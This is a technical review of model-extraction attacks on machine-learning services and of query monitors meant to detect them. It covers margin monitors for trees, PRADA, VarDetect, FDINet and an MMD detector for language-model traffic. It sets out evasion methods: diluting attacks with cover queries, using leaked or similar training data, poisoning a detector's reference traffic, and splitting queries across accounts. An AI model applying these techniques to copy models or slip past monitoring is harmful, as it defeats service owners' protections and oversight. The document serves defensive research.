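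The distribution of the data may matter more. If a few extreme wines stretch the range of a feature, most random values will lie in a nearly empty region, and few cover queries will reach the small leaves where ordinary wines cluster. Quiring and colleagues don't report how the cover queries spread over the leaves or how many fell in the margins, either of which would help test this guess.

In the College result, the random cover queries neither helped the attacker nor set off the alarm early, which suggests that many of the leaves under attack received hardly any cover. If the queries had reached most of the 19 leaves and usually missed the margins, they should have helped the attacker. If they had usually landed in a margin instead, they would have set off the alarm on their own long before the account had sent 9,000 queries.

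Testing several amounts of random cover could show which of the two obstacles was responsible. If 400 cover queries per attack query had worked where 40 failed, the problem would have been leaves that were too small to hit with 40. If 400 had also failed, the random inputs were probably landing in the margins too often. Quiring and colleagues report random cover only at 40 queries per attack query, so their results can't show whether more would have worked.

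The price of queries alone would not have stopped such an attacker. At Google's minimum price in 2016, the 86,354 queries on Orange Juice would cost about $43, compared with $2.40 for copying the whole tree from a service without a monitor. At the speed of Tramèr and colleagues' online attack on BigML, the disguised attack would take about 13 hours instead of 44 minutes. A daily limit on queries would therefore slow a disguised attack far more than an undisguised one.

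### Cover from the attack's own answers

An attacker without training data could send better cover queries than random inputs. In the published paper, Quiring and colleagues argue that an attacker must first locate some leaves to choose cover queries more cleverly, and that the monitor will detect the attack before then. They didn't test this claim, and the three-leaf tree suggests it isn't always true.

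In that example, the attacker already knew from the first three queries an input in each of the two leaves that the line search would cross: (2, 1) in leaf A and (10, 1) in leaf C. Neither input was near the cut.

Without cover, the alarm went off at the tenth query, with shares of 3/5 in leaf A and 2/5 in leaf C. If the attacker had repeated (2, 1) and (10, 1) five times each before continuing the search, the shares would have been 3/10 and 2/10, and $\varphi$ would have been 0.17 instead of 0.33. The attacker can tell from the leaf identifiers which leaf needs more cover. Once the attacker has completely mapped a leaf's box, it can send cover queries to the centre of that box.

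Larger trees make this harder. The end of a line may be far from the cut along one feature but inside the margin along another, and the attacker cannot check. In a narrow leaf, every input the attacker knows may be close to an edge. A long line can also cross several leaves between its ends, and the attacker discovers those leaves only if a midpoint falls in them.

The service can make repeated cover queries useless by counting identical queries only once. The attacker would respond by varying the values slightly, which has no drawback if the input is far enough from the edges.

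When the attacker has to send cover queries also depends on how far back the monitor counts. If it counts all queries since the customer opened the account, the attacker can send the cover before the first close query, so that the ratio stays low once the close queries begin. If it counted only recent queries, the attacker would have to keep sending cover throughout the attack, but the monitor would also drop earlier close queries from its count if the attacker spread them over a long period.

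### A linear SVM has only two regions

The obstacles that protect a tree are much weaker for an SVM. The reasoning below is geometric, because the claim that the defence also works for SVMs has not been tested.

For a linear SVM, the attacker needs only one input far from the boundary on each side, whether the service keeps one overall ratio or a separate one for each side. This avoids the obstacle found with decision trees, where the attacker has to reach almost every leaf.

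The two inputs are easy to find because a line search shows which way the boundary lies. If the attacker moves the opposite way along the same feature, the weighted sum moves further from zero with every step until the feature reaches the end of its range. For the earlier target, $\text{sign}(2x_1 + x_2 - 4)$, the sum is −4 at the origin and 8 at (4, 4), so both inputs are safe cover if the service counts a query as close when the sum is between −0.5 and 0.5.

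With cover like this, $c$ is zero and the condition becomes $k > (a - \tau)/\tau$. Even if every attack query falls in the margin ($a = 1$), the attacker needs $k > 2.33$. Three cover queries per attack query keep the ratio at 0.25. If the service counts each side separately, the attacker can use an attack query's label to tell which side it fell on and send the three cover queries to that side.

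This would make the attack four times as expensive. Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied a handwritten-digit classifier with 900 queries for 9 cents; the same attack would now take 3,600 queries and cost 36 cents. Random cover would also work better than it does against a tree, because the attacker has only one strip to avoid, however many features the inputs have, whereas each additional edge of a tree's leaf adds another strip.

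An SVM with a Gaussian kernel is somewhat harder for the attacker, because its weighted sum approaches the constant $\beta$ as an input moves far from all the support vectors. Moving further away therefore doesn't keep increasing the sum, and if $\beta$ is close to zero, distant inputs fall in the margin. The attacker would instead need an input from the middle of each class. An ordinary example might do, and finding two is still much less work than finding one for each of 60 or more leaves.

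The service could count close queries without dividing by the total. Cover queries would then no longer help, but the service would penalise its largest customers. If 2% of honest queries fall in the margin, a customer who sends 45,000 of them produces 900 close queries, as many as the entire attack on the digit classifier.

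## Cover queries drawn from known training data

Random cover queries did not help the attacker on College and Wine Quality, even at 40 per attack query. An attacker who holds part of the training data can make better cover queries, because training examples lie where real inputs do. Quiring and colleagues also tested this attacker, and most of the protection that had held against random cover queries disappeared.

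### Why training examples make good cover

Few training examples fall inside the margins, because the service places the margins where training examples are rare. In the three-leaf tree, none of leaf A's five examples is in its margin along $x_1$, while 21% of random inputs are. The same holds for leaf C. Exceptions occur mainly in leaves with many examples, where one outlier adds so little to the estimated density that it can fall inside the margin.

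This matters most in leaves where so many random inputs land in a margin that random cover queries can never work. If the cover queries are instead known examples that never land in a margin, the dilution formula gives only 1.7 cover queries per attack query when 80% of the attack queries are in the margin.

Cover queries drawn from the training data also reach small leaves, because the number that land in a leaf depends on its share of the data, not its volume. In the earlier example with 89 leaves, a leaf that fills 0.01% of the input space got about 0.36 random cover queries per attack query. If that leaf holds 9 of 800 training wines, cover drawn from the full training set gives it about 40 per attack query at the same overall rate.

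An attacker with only part of the training set may have no example in that leaf, however.

### The experiment with leaked data

Quiring and colleagues gave the attacker between 10% and 50% of the examples used to train the tree and set its margins. Since they trained on half of each data set, 10% is about 80 wines for Wine Quality and seven or eight flowers for Iris. The attacker sent 1, 5 or 40 of these examples between consecutive path-finding queries. The table gives the extracted fraction, averaged over five runs.

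| Data set | Cover queries per attack query | 10% known | 20% known | 30% known | 40% known | 50% known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 1 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Iris | 5 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Iris | 40 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Carseats | 1 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Carseats | 5 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Carseats | 40 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
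| College | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| College | 5 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| College | 40 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Orange Juice | 1 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Orange Juice | 5 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Orange Juice | 40 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wine Quality | 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Wine Quality | 5 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
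| Wine Quality | 40 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One cover query per attack query helps the attacker little, even with more known training data. The attacker recovers between 12% and 30% of the leaves, compared with 9% to 20% without cover. The dilution formula suggests why. At this rate, a leaf's ratio is the average of the shares of attack and cover queries that fall in the margin, so it stays below 0.3 only if the two shares add up to less than 0.6. If more than 60% of the attack queries fall in the margin, the ratio is too high even when every cover query avoids it, so knowing another hundred wines doesn't help.

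With five cover queries, the amount of training data the attacker knows starts to matter. An attacker who knows 20% of the training set recovers more than half of the leaves on every data set except College. At 30%, the attacker recovers between 69% and 89% of the leaves on those four data sets. On College, the attacker never recovers more than 32%, even with half of the training set.

With forty cover queries, an attacker who knows 10% of the training data extracts 0.29 to 0.76 of the tree. The fraction rises to between 0.64 and 0.92 when the attacker knows 20%, and at 50% the attacker copies the whole tree on all five data sets.

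Quiring and colleagues write that the defence can still block an attacker who has part of the training data, and that 40 cover queries aren't enough to extract the whole tree when the attacker has 10% of the data. Both statements are correct, but their table shows that the defence is much weaker when the attacker has 20%. The attacker then recovers at least 87% of the leaves on four of the five data sets.

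The averages may also include complete copies. If the ratio stays below the threshold until the attack ends, the attacker has every leaf. An average of 0.91 could therefore mean four complete copies and one attack that the monitor blocked at 0.55. The paper doesn't report how many runs ended in an alarm, which a service's operator would probably most want to know.

Knowing more of the training data also makes the attack cheaper. Path-finding needs about 9,600 attack queries for the wine tree. An attacker who knows 30% of the training set can steal the whole tree with 40 cover queries per attack query, or about 394,000 queries in total. One who knows 50% needs only five per attack query, or about 58,000 in total. At Google's minimum price in 2016, the first attack would cost $197 and the second $29.

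### Known examples compared with random inputs

Knowing a small part of the training data doesn't always help the attacker. With 40 cover queries per attack query and 10% of the data known, the attacker recovered 46% of the Orange Juice leaves, against 48% with random cover. On Carseats, the attacker recovered 50% with known data and 46% with random cover. Each figure comes from only five runs, so these differences mean little.

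On Iris, the known examples did worse than random inputs, with an extracted fraction of 0.76 against 1.00. Seven or eight known flowers can easily miss one of the tree's four or five leaves, and repeating them doesn't give the attacker any cover in that leaf. Random inputs don't have this problem in such a small tree because most of its leaves are probably large.

The gain came where random cover had failed, with the extracted fraction rising from 0.08 to 0.29 on College and from 0.11 to 0.43 on Wine Quality. An attacker with a small leak of training data could mix both kinds of cover, using random inputs for large leaves and known examples for small ones, but Quiring and colleagues didn't test this.

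### How many leaves a leak reaches

Quiring and colleagues explain the improvement by saying that with more known points, the cover queries spread more equally over the leaves. A simple model shows how far this explanation goes. It is an illustration, not something they calculated. Suppose every leaf holds the same number $n$ of training examples and the attacker knows each example with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance that the attacker knows at least one example in a given leaf is then

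$$1-(1-q)^n .$$

Wine Quality has about 800 training examples and 89.4 leaves, so $n$ is about 8.9. The chance is 61% when the attacker knows 10% of the data, 86% when the attacker knows 20%, and 96% when the attacker knows 30%. With 40 cover queries, the measured extracted fractions were 0.43, 0.91 and 1.00, respectively.

The two sets of numbers needn't match exactly, because the model predicts how many leaves the attacker can cover and the experiment measures how many they recover. The alarm connects the two. If the ratio is 0.8 in leaves without cover and 0.1 in leaves with it, as assumed earlier, the attacker must cover a little over 71% of the leaves to stay below the threshold. They cover less than this at 10% known and more at 20%, which would explain the jump between the two columns.

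The model works about equally well for Orange Juice, which has nearly the same number of examples per leaf. It does badly on College:

| Data set | Training examples per leaf | Leaves reached at 10% known (model) | Extracted fraction at 10% | Leaves reached at 20% known (model) | Extracted fraction at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 16.3 | 82% | 0.76 | 97% | 0.91 |
| Carseats | 15.2 | 80% | 0.50 | 97% | 0.87 |
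| College | 20.7 | 89% | 0.29 | 99% | 0.64 |
| Orange Juice | 9.1 | 62% | 0.46 | 87% | 0.92 |
| Wine Quality | 8.9 | 61% | 0.43 | 86% | 0.91 |

College was the hardest tree to cover in the experiment, although under the model it should be the easiest because it has the most training examples per leaf.

The most likely cause is the assumption that all leaves hold the same number of examples. If two of College's 19 leaves held 300 of its roughly 388 training examples, the other 17 would share the remaining 88, about five each. An attacker who knew 10% of the data would then have an example in only about 48% of the leaves, not 89%. At 20% known, the figure would be about 72%, barely enough to avoid the alarm.

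The same invented split would explain why five cover queries never sufficed on College. Most of them would land in the two large leaves, so each small leaf would receive only about 1.3 cover queries per attack query. Its ratio would then be 0.35 even if no cover query fell in a margin, and the average over all 19 leaves would be about 0.32, just above the threshold. With 40 cover queries, a small leaf would receive about ten per attack query, which is more than enough.

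Quiring and colleagues report only the average number of leaves, so we can't tell whether College's trees look like this. College also has the most features, 17, so its examples may fall in margins more often. But that can't be the full explanation. With 40 cover queries per attack query, the cover queries almost entirely determine a well-covered leaf's ratio, and the attacker recovered every leaf of the College trees when it knew 50% of the training data. So the examples must have fallen in the margins less than about 30% of the time, averaged over the leaves.

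Real leaks may also be less evenly spread than the model assumes. If a lender loses the files of one branch, the attacker gets many examples from the leaves where that branch's customers fall and perhaps none from the others. A leak of 30% of the training data could then give worse cover than a random 10%.

### Getting more out of the same examples

The attacker in the experiment apparently didn't choose cover queries to suit the leaf under attack. Since each answer identifies the leaf, an attacker can send every known example once, record its leaf, and use that record to choose later cover queries for each leaf it attacks.

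Suppose 80% of attack queries fall in the margin and none of the known examples do. Sending two cover queries to the same leaf as each attack query would keep that leaf's ratio at about 0.27. An attacker with an example in every leaf could then copy the wine tree with about 29,000 queries, half the number needed for the five-to-one attack in the table. If the difficulty with College's small leaves arises because cover piles up in the large ones, as seems to be the case, targeting would remove it too. For leaves without a known example, the attacker could use inputs that path-finding has already found there.

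The service has the training set too, so it could make this harder by excluding from its counts any query that exactly matches a training example. It could also look for repeated queries. With 40 cover queries per attack query and 30% of the wines known, the attacker sends each known wine about 1,600 times, which no honest customer would do.

The attacker can get around both checks by varying the examples slightly, as with any repeated cover queries. The exact-match check would also discard honest queries if the features have only a few possible values, because different customers then often send identical inputs.

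### Data that only resemble the training set

An attacker may not need leaked training data. The simulated honest users ended with a ratio of 0.2 or less without sending any training examples, and anyone with data from the same source can send the same kind of query.

If a fifth of such cover queries fall in the margin and 80% of the attack queries do, the attacker needs more than five cover queries per attack query. Forty would bring the ratio down to about 0.21. This estimate is rough, because 0.2 was the highest final value on any data set and is an average over leaves. But it suggests that similar data still work as cover, though they require somewhat more queries than actual training examples do.

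An attacker who knows training data is more plausible than the word "leak" suggests. In the preprint, Quiring and colleagues call the scenario realistic if the attacker can make some assumptions about the training data. The five data sets they use are public.

Evidence from neural networks also suggests that similar data are nearly as useful as the training data, at least as attack queries. Xiao (2025), in *A Study on Learning-based Model Extraction Attacks and Defense Methods*, trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. An attacker then chose queries from a pool of 25,000 pictures and trained a surrogate on the answers. When the pool contained none of the training pictures, the surrogate agreed with the target on 90.32% of test inputs. Agreement rose to 91.29% when half of the pool came from the training set, and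 to 92.30% when the pool was identical to the training set.

Training pictures do help, and Xiao presents this as evidence that they are worth finding. But all three pools came from the same collection, so even the attacker with no training pictures had very similar ones. Knowing the exact training set added only two percentage points over using those similar pictures.

Xiao also describes how an attacker can find out which pictures the target was trained on. The method combines extraction with membership inference, an attack that guesses from a model's answers whether a given example was in its training set. This is possible because a model's probabilities tend to follow a different pattern for examples it was trained on. The combined attack, called MExMI, runs in rounds:

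1. Query the target with some pictures from the pool, and build a membership test from the answers.
2. Train the surrogate on the answers, giving more weight to pictures that the test identifies as training data.
3. Run the membership test on the surrogate for the rest of the pool, which costs no queries, and discard the pictures that don't look like training data.
4. Choose the next queries from those that remain, and repeat until the query budget runs out.

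A better surrogate makes the membership test more accurate, which in turn helps the test select better queries for the surrogate. Xiao reports that 84.13% of the pictures the attack identified as training data were in the training set. An attacker who starts with a large public collection could therefore obtain both a copy of the classifier and a list of its probable training examples.

This method largely fails on a decision tree, which gives the same answer for every input in a leaf, whether or not that input was a training example. The failure matters little to an attacker who only wants cover, because cover queries only need to resemble the training data.

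### Defences that expect unusual queries

Many defences for neural networks assume that an attacker's inputs come from a different distribution from the training data. Such inputs are called out-of-distribution.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *MISLEADER* that it is increasingly risky to assume an attacker's queries will look different from a customer's. Developers now train large models on broad public data, and an attacker can collect similar data and use it to write queries that may look just like a customer's. The assumption seemed reasonable because a service reveals only its answers and companies keep their training data confidential.

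Xiao's overview of earlier work shows a similar pattern. It rates two query monitors for neural networks, PRADA and VarDetect, as effective against seven extraction attacks and ineffective against three. Those three all take their queries from public collections of real data, while most of the other seven generate artificial inputs. The three attacks don't need cover queries because their own queries already look ordinary.

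Cheng and colleagues respond by giving up on telling attackers from customers. Their defence, MISLEADER, replaces the original model $f_t$ with a model $d$ that should be accurate for customers and hard to copy for everyone. Training looks for the $d$ that maximises

$$U(f_t, d; P) - \lambda\, U(f_s, f_t; Q).$$

Here $U$ measures agreement between two models on a scale from 0 to 1, $P$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs, and $Q$ is the distribution of the attacker's queries. The surrogate $f_s$ is the model an attacker would get by training on $d$'s answers, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the service will give up for protection.

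The service doesn't know $Q$, so it simulates the attacker's queries by cropping, flipping, distorting and recolouring its own training pictures. It trains a simulated surrogate on the answers to these queries, then adjusts $d$ to stay close to the original model on ordinary pictures while increasing the surrogate's errors. The finished defence averages the answers of three such models with different architectures.

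On CIFAR-10, this reduced the accuracy of one attack's surrogate from 87.4% to 40.7% when the service returned probabilities. When the service returned only labels, the accuracy of a different attack's surrogate fell less, from 84.7% to 71.0%. The defended service was slightly more accurate than the original, at 95.5% compared with 94.9%.

Those attackers generated artificial queries, however, whereas the defence was motivated by attackers with realistic data. Against Knockoff Nets, an attack that queries with pictures similar to the training data, Cheng and colleagues report an advantage of more than 5% over other defences in many cases, which is much weaker evidence. All the defences they compared change the model or its answers, so the experiments don't measure how often a query monitor fails against realistic data. They argue against relying on queries being unusual but don't test the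 claim directly, although the leaked-data results for the margin monitor are consistent with it.

### Whether such an attacker still needs the copy

An attacker who has half of the training data might not bother to steal the model. Leaked training data usually include the correct labels, so the attacker can train a tree on 400 wines without sending any queries. In the table, the monitor therefore fails most against attackers who could already build a fair substitute. When the attacker knew only 10% of the training data, and a tree trained on that data alone would presumably be poor, the monitor still hid more than half of the leaves from the attacker on three data sets, and exactly half on Carseats.

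The attacker may have only the inputs, such as a file of loan applications without the lender's decisions. The classifier's answers then supply the missing labels, but an approximate copy doesn't require path-finding. The attacker can send the 400 known inputs as ordinary queries and train a surrogate on the labels. That takes 400 queries instead of 58,000, and the monitor should be no more likely to flag the sequence than an honest user's.

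Neither shortcut provides an exact copy. Tree training is greedy, so a tree trained on half of the data can place its cuts differently or use different features. Its predictions may be about as accurate as the target's and still differ in many individual cases. Those cases matter to an attacker who wants to know exactly which applications a particular lender will approve, or which messages a particular filter will let through. This attacker still has a reason to run path-finding, which is much easier to hide with known data.

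## Other monitors, and evading them with extra queries or accounts

The margin monitor computes a share, which an attacker can lower by adding enough cover queries. Other monitors measure how much an account could have learned, how far apart its queries are, or how closely they resemble ordinary traffic. Extra queries can defeat most of these too, though some monitors take more than others. An attacker can also divide the queries among several accounts, which weakens every monitor that keeps a separate history for each account.

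### What an account could have learned

*Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) proposed two monitors for decision trees. Both estimate how much of the tree a customer could rebuild from the answers received so far, whether or not the queries look suspicious.

One of them trains its own tree on the customer's queries and the service's answers, as an attacker might. It then tests this tree on a validation set $S$ from the model's owner. The score uses entropy, a standard measure of how mixed a set of examples is. If a share $p_i$ of the examples belongs to class $i$, the entropy is

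$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

A set split evenly between two classes has an entropy of 1, and a set with a single class has an entropy of 0. A tree $T$ sorts the validation examples into its leaves, with $S_l$ in leaf $l$. Its information gain is the average drop in entropy:

$$IG(T) = H(S) - \sum_l \frac{|S_l|}{|S|}\, H(S_l).$$

The customer's extraction status is the gain of the monitor's tree as a percentage of the gain of the service's own tree.

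Suppose the validation set contains four applicants who should get "grant" and four who should get "refuse", and the service's tree separates them perfectly, so its gain is 1. The monitor's tree has two leaves with four applicants each, three from one class and one from the other. Each leaf has an entropy of about 0.81, so the gain is 0.19 and the extraction status is 19%. Yet this tree classifies six of the eight applicants correctly, so a low status doesn't mean the copy is useless.

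The other monitor stores, for each leaf, only the smallest box containing all the customer's queries in that leaf. It adds up the volumes of these boxes for each class, divides the sum by the total volume of the class, and weights the result by how common the class is in the training data.

In the three-leaf tree, path-finding has mapped leaf A after 25 queries. The queries in A then span the leaf along both features, so their box covers nearly all of it. In leaves B and C, the queries so far all lie on a single line, so their boxes have no area. If each leaf has its own class, the monitor therefore counts only A as learned, which matches what the attacker has mapped.

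Cover queries can't lower this score, because adding a query never shrinks a box. But for the same reason, an honest customer's score can only rise as they keep using the service. How fast it rises depends on the number of features. Nine evenly spread queries in a leaf cover, on average, 80% of its width along each feature. With two features, their box fills about 64% of the leaf, and with ten features only about 11%. Path-finding searches the full width of a leaf along every feature, so its box fills the leaf however many features there are. The score should therefore distinguish attackers from honest customers best when a tree has many continuous features.

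Kesarwani and colleagues tested the monitors on four of the BigML trees that Tramèr and colleagues had copied, against attackers who used path-finding or random queries. The box score followed the accuracy of the attacker's copy more closely than the information gain did. The information gain was too high early in a path-finding attack, because the monitor's tree learned from every answer while the attacker recorded only finished leaves. The box score doesn't work for categorical features, which have no width, so they could test only the information-gain monitor on the steak survey.

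The experiments tested only attackers, so they give no false alarm rate. *FDINet* later adapted the information-gain monitor to neural networks by training a stand-in model on each customer's queries. Honest customers scored high, because ordinary inputs reveal a lot about what a classifier does, while two attacks that used artificial images scored low. The adaptation differs considerably from the original, so this is only weak evidence about trees, but the monitor's tree would also learn a lot from an honest customer's queries.

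### Distances between queries

PRADA, a monitor for neural networks that Juuti and colleagues published in 2018, uses only the queries. For each new query, it records the distance to the nearest earlier query from the same account. It raises an alarm when these distances no longer follow a bell curve, on the assumption that an honest customer's distances do.

The line search in the loan example would probably fail this test. After the queries at the two ends, 0 and 8, the distances from each new query to the nearest earlier one are 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. A few are large and the rest are close to zero, unlike a bell curve. Juuti and colleagues focused mainly on attackers who start from a few real images and alter each one slightly many times, which also produces many unusually small distances.

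PRADA also considers an attacker who sends dummy queries to make the distances between queries look normal again. The attacker can choose these cover queries without knowing anything about the model or its training data, because each only has to be a suitable distance from the attacker's own earlier queries, which the attacker can calculate. A cover query against the margin monitor must instead land far from the boundary, which the attacker can't see.

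Many attackers wouldn't need dummy queries to evade PRADA. In the tests that *FDINet* reports on four image classifiers, PRADA flagged 97% to 100% of 500-query batches from attacks that alter known images, but only 0% to 39% from attacks that use public photographs or artificial images. The 39% came from a classifier on which PRADA also flagged 36% of honest batches, so it did hardly better than chance there. It did even worse on text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, published in 2026, tested the original method on queries to language models, where it raised alarms for 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers.

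### Comparing queries with the training data

*Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) presents VarDetect, a monitor for image classifiers that compares an account's queries with the service's training images. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress inputs and reconstruct them, first converts each image into a code of 32 numbers. Training pushes the codes of the service's own images towards one region and those of noisy versions towards another, so the service needs no examples of attacks. VarDetect keeps an account's latest 100 queries and raises an alarm when their codes differ too much from those of the training images.

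The difference is a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistical measure for comparing two sets of points. It needs a function that gives the similarity of two points, such as the Gaussian kernel of an SVM. If $\bar k(X,Y)$ is the average similarity between a point in $X$ and a point in $Y$, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(X,Y) = \bar k(X,X) + \bar k(Y,Y) - 2\,\bar k(X,Y).$$

This is zero when the points in each set are as similar to the other set as to their own, and it grows as the sets move apart.

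The formula also gives the effect of cover queries. Suppose a share $\rho$ of an account's queries are attack queries and the rest are distributed like the training data. Ignoring random variation, the MMD is then $\rho$ times its value for the attack queries alone. On a set of small clothing pictures, undiluted attacks scored between 1.5 and 2.5, and the alarm threshold was 0.25. Attacks diluted to a 15% share should therefore score about 0.23 to 0.38, and those diluted to 5% about 0.08 to 0.13. This roughly fits tests by Pal and colleagues, in which the monitor caught such attackers at 15% and missed them at 5%.

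They repeated the test with pictures of traffic signs and house numbers. The monitor caught every attacker when attack queries made up 15% of the total, except one who queried the traffic-sign classifier with unrelated photographs, and it caught that one at 25%. Pal and colleagues conclude that the monitor multiplies the number of queries an attack needs by 4 to 6.67. But the monitor still caught the attackers at those multiples, so evading it takes more queries. For the clothing pictures, it takes somewhere between 6.67 and 20 times the original number.

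The threshold for these results is also a little uncertain, because the main text gives 0.25 and the appendix gives 0.5. On two of the three data sets, honest customers who sent a related kind of picture missing from the training data, such as a new type of traffic sign, were flagged at 0.25 but not at 0.5.

Blocking accounts at 0.25 ruined the copies of attackers who used unrelated photographs. Their accuracy fell from between 81% and 94% to between 7% and 16%. Attackers who altered real images of the right kind kept much more:

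| Target | Accuracy of copy, no monitor | Accuracy of copy, with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 84.7% | 75.5% |
| Traffic signs | 90.4% | 54.1% |
| House numbers | 71.1% | 41.4% |

Pal and colleagues also tested an attacker who had full access to the autoencoder and altered images until their codes resembled those of training images. The attack failed at every setting they tried. They tested only one fairly simple method, on handwritten digits, so a more determined attacker might still succeed.

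*FDINet* compares queries with training images using the target network's internal representations. The monitor selects 20 or 100 training images per class that the network classifies with high confidence. For each query, it measures the distance to the selected images of the predicted class at five layers of the network. A small second classifier, trained beforehand on the service's own images and a set of outside images, uses these distances to predict whether the query belongs to an attack. The monitor averages the predictions over a batch and raises an alarm if the average is too high. With batches of 500 queries, it caught 80% to 100% of batches from six attacks without flagging any honest ones.

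One adaptive attacker altered each image so that a public network responded to it much as to a training image. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, this reduced detection of one attack from about 80% to between 32% and 51%, depending on the public network. The paper calls this a slight decrease, which seems to understate it.

Another attacker added ordinary-looking images as cover queries until the monitor accepted each batch. For 50,000 attack queries, this took between 75,000 and 241,000 cover queries, an increase of about 150% to 481%. The paper reports the overhead as 252% to 581% because it divides the total number of queries by the original number. Attack queries therefore made up between 17% and 40% of the accepted traffic, a much higher share than VarDetect would have allowed on the clothing pictures. This comparison is rough because the two monitors faced different attacks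 on different data.

### A monitor for language-model traffic

VarDetect (2021) and *FDINet* (2023) both protect image classifiers. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* applies the same statistic as VarDetect to text. Its detector turns each query into a list of numbers using a sentence encoder, a model that gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. It then computes the squared MMD between 1,500 incoming queries and each of 20 batches of 1,500 past ordinary queries, and averages the results.

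To set the threshold, the service compares pairs of ordinary batches and takes the value that only 5% of these comparisons exceed, so it needs no examples of attacks. The detector flagged only 0.3% of ordinary batches, presumably because it averages 20 comparisons, and an average varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold.

The experiments covered fourteen combinations of attack and ordinary queries. The table gives the share of batches that raised an alarm. For comparison, it includes PRADA, adapted to the same batches, and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far queries are from the centre of the ordinary queries, relative to the spread of those queries.

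| Attack queries in the batch | Cover queries per attack query | MMD | Mahalanobis | PRADA, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (false alarms) | – | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 19 | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 9 | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 3 | 100% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| 50% | 1 | 100% | 99.0% | 66.3% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

The Mahalanobis distance caught more of the most diluted attacks, but it also flagged one ordinary batch in seven, which is more false alarms than a large service could investigate.

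Detection drops sharply when the attack share falls from 10% to 5% because the detector uses the square of the MMD. A 10% share produces a hundredth of the score of an undiluted attack, and a 5% share a four-hundredth. Random variation between ordinary batches is roughly inversely proportional to batch size, so catching attacks at half the share requires batches about four times as large. On five of the fourteen combinations, raising the batch size from 100 to 1,500 queries increased detection at a 5% share from 1.2% to 74.4%.

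But an attack can be over before a large batch is full. Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed only 900 queries to copy their digit classifier. The risk of detection grows for an attacker who needs more. If attack queries make up 5% of each batch, sending 1,500 of them takes 20 full batches. If each batch independently had a 59% chance of raising an alarm, the attacker would almost certainly be caught, while an honest customer who sent 20 batches would have about a 6% chance of at least one false alarm. The chances probably aren't independent, though. The 59% is an average over the fourteen combinations, and detection was harder when the attack queries came from Wikipedia text, which resembled the ordinary queries, so an attacker who chose queries well could escape detection in many batches in a row.

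The paper tested two attackers who tried to choose such queries. Their target was a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Both adapted an existing attack to prefer queries that the detector would classify as ordinary. At a 5% share, detection fell from 84% to 70% for one and to 78% for the other. At 10% and above, the detector still caught all of them.

Adapting the attacks made the copies worse. The original attack's copy agreed with the target on 78.3% of test reviews, while the adapted attacks' copies agreed on 70.1% and 70.9%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the attackers lost more than a quarter of their gain over guessing in exchange for a modest reduction in risk. Cover queries don't have this drawback, because the attacker leaves the attack queries unchanged and only pays for extra queries. The paper also warns that stronger attackers could search a larger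 pool of queries or paraphrase them.

A patient attacker could instead corrupt the record of ordinary traffic. If attack queries go unnoticed for long enough, the service may include them in the batches it uses for comparison. In this experiment, the paper put attack queries into those batches and recalculated the threshold:

| Attack queries in the reference | Alarms on clean batches | Alarms at a 5% share | Alarms at a 10% share |
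|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The pattern follows from the formula for the MMD. If the reference contains a share $r$ of attack queries and the incoming batch a share $\rho$, the squared MMD is proportional to $(\rho - r)^2$, so only the difference between the shares matters. The detector raises an alarm for about 60% of batches when the shares differ by five percentage points, for 90% or more when they differ by ten, and almost never when they are equal. If the reference is 10% attack traffic, the detector therefore treats an attack at that share as normal and raises alarms on honest customers. The paper recommends that services build the reference from trusted queries and control how they update it.

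### Splitting the attack over several accounts

An attacker can spread queries across many accounts so that each account's history reveals less. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai et al., 2026) cites a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, about large-scale campaigns that used many accounts to copy abilities of its models. The campaigns concentrated on a few valuable abilities: reasoning, using tools and writing code. This kind of copying, called distillation, is a surrogate attack on a much larger scale.

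In *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) tested what they call the single-client assumption, that all the queries in an attack come from one identity. They ran PRADA against an attack of 2,500 queries on a classifier of handwritten digits, with one account, with 400 accounts, and with 400 accounts whose queries the service pooled in one history. In a fourth test, the attacker also mixed in ordinary queries. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of attack queries that the monitor flagged, and is 100% only if both are.

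| Test | Correct alarms | Attack queries flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account | 100% | 46.2% | 63.2% |
| Many accounts, separate histories | no alarms on the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Many accounts, one shared history | 100% | 83.1% | 90.8% |
| Shared history, 99% ordinary queries | 1.0% | 99.3% | 2.0% |

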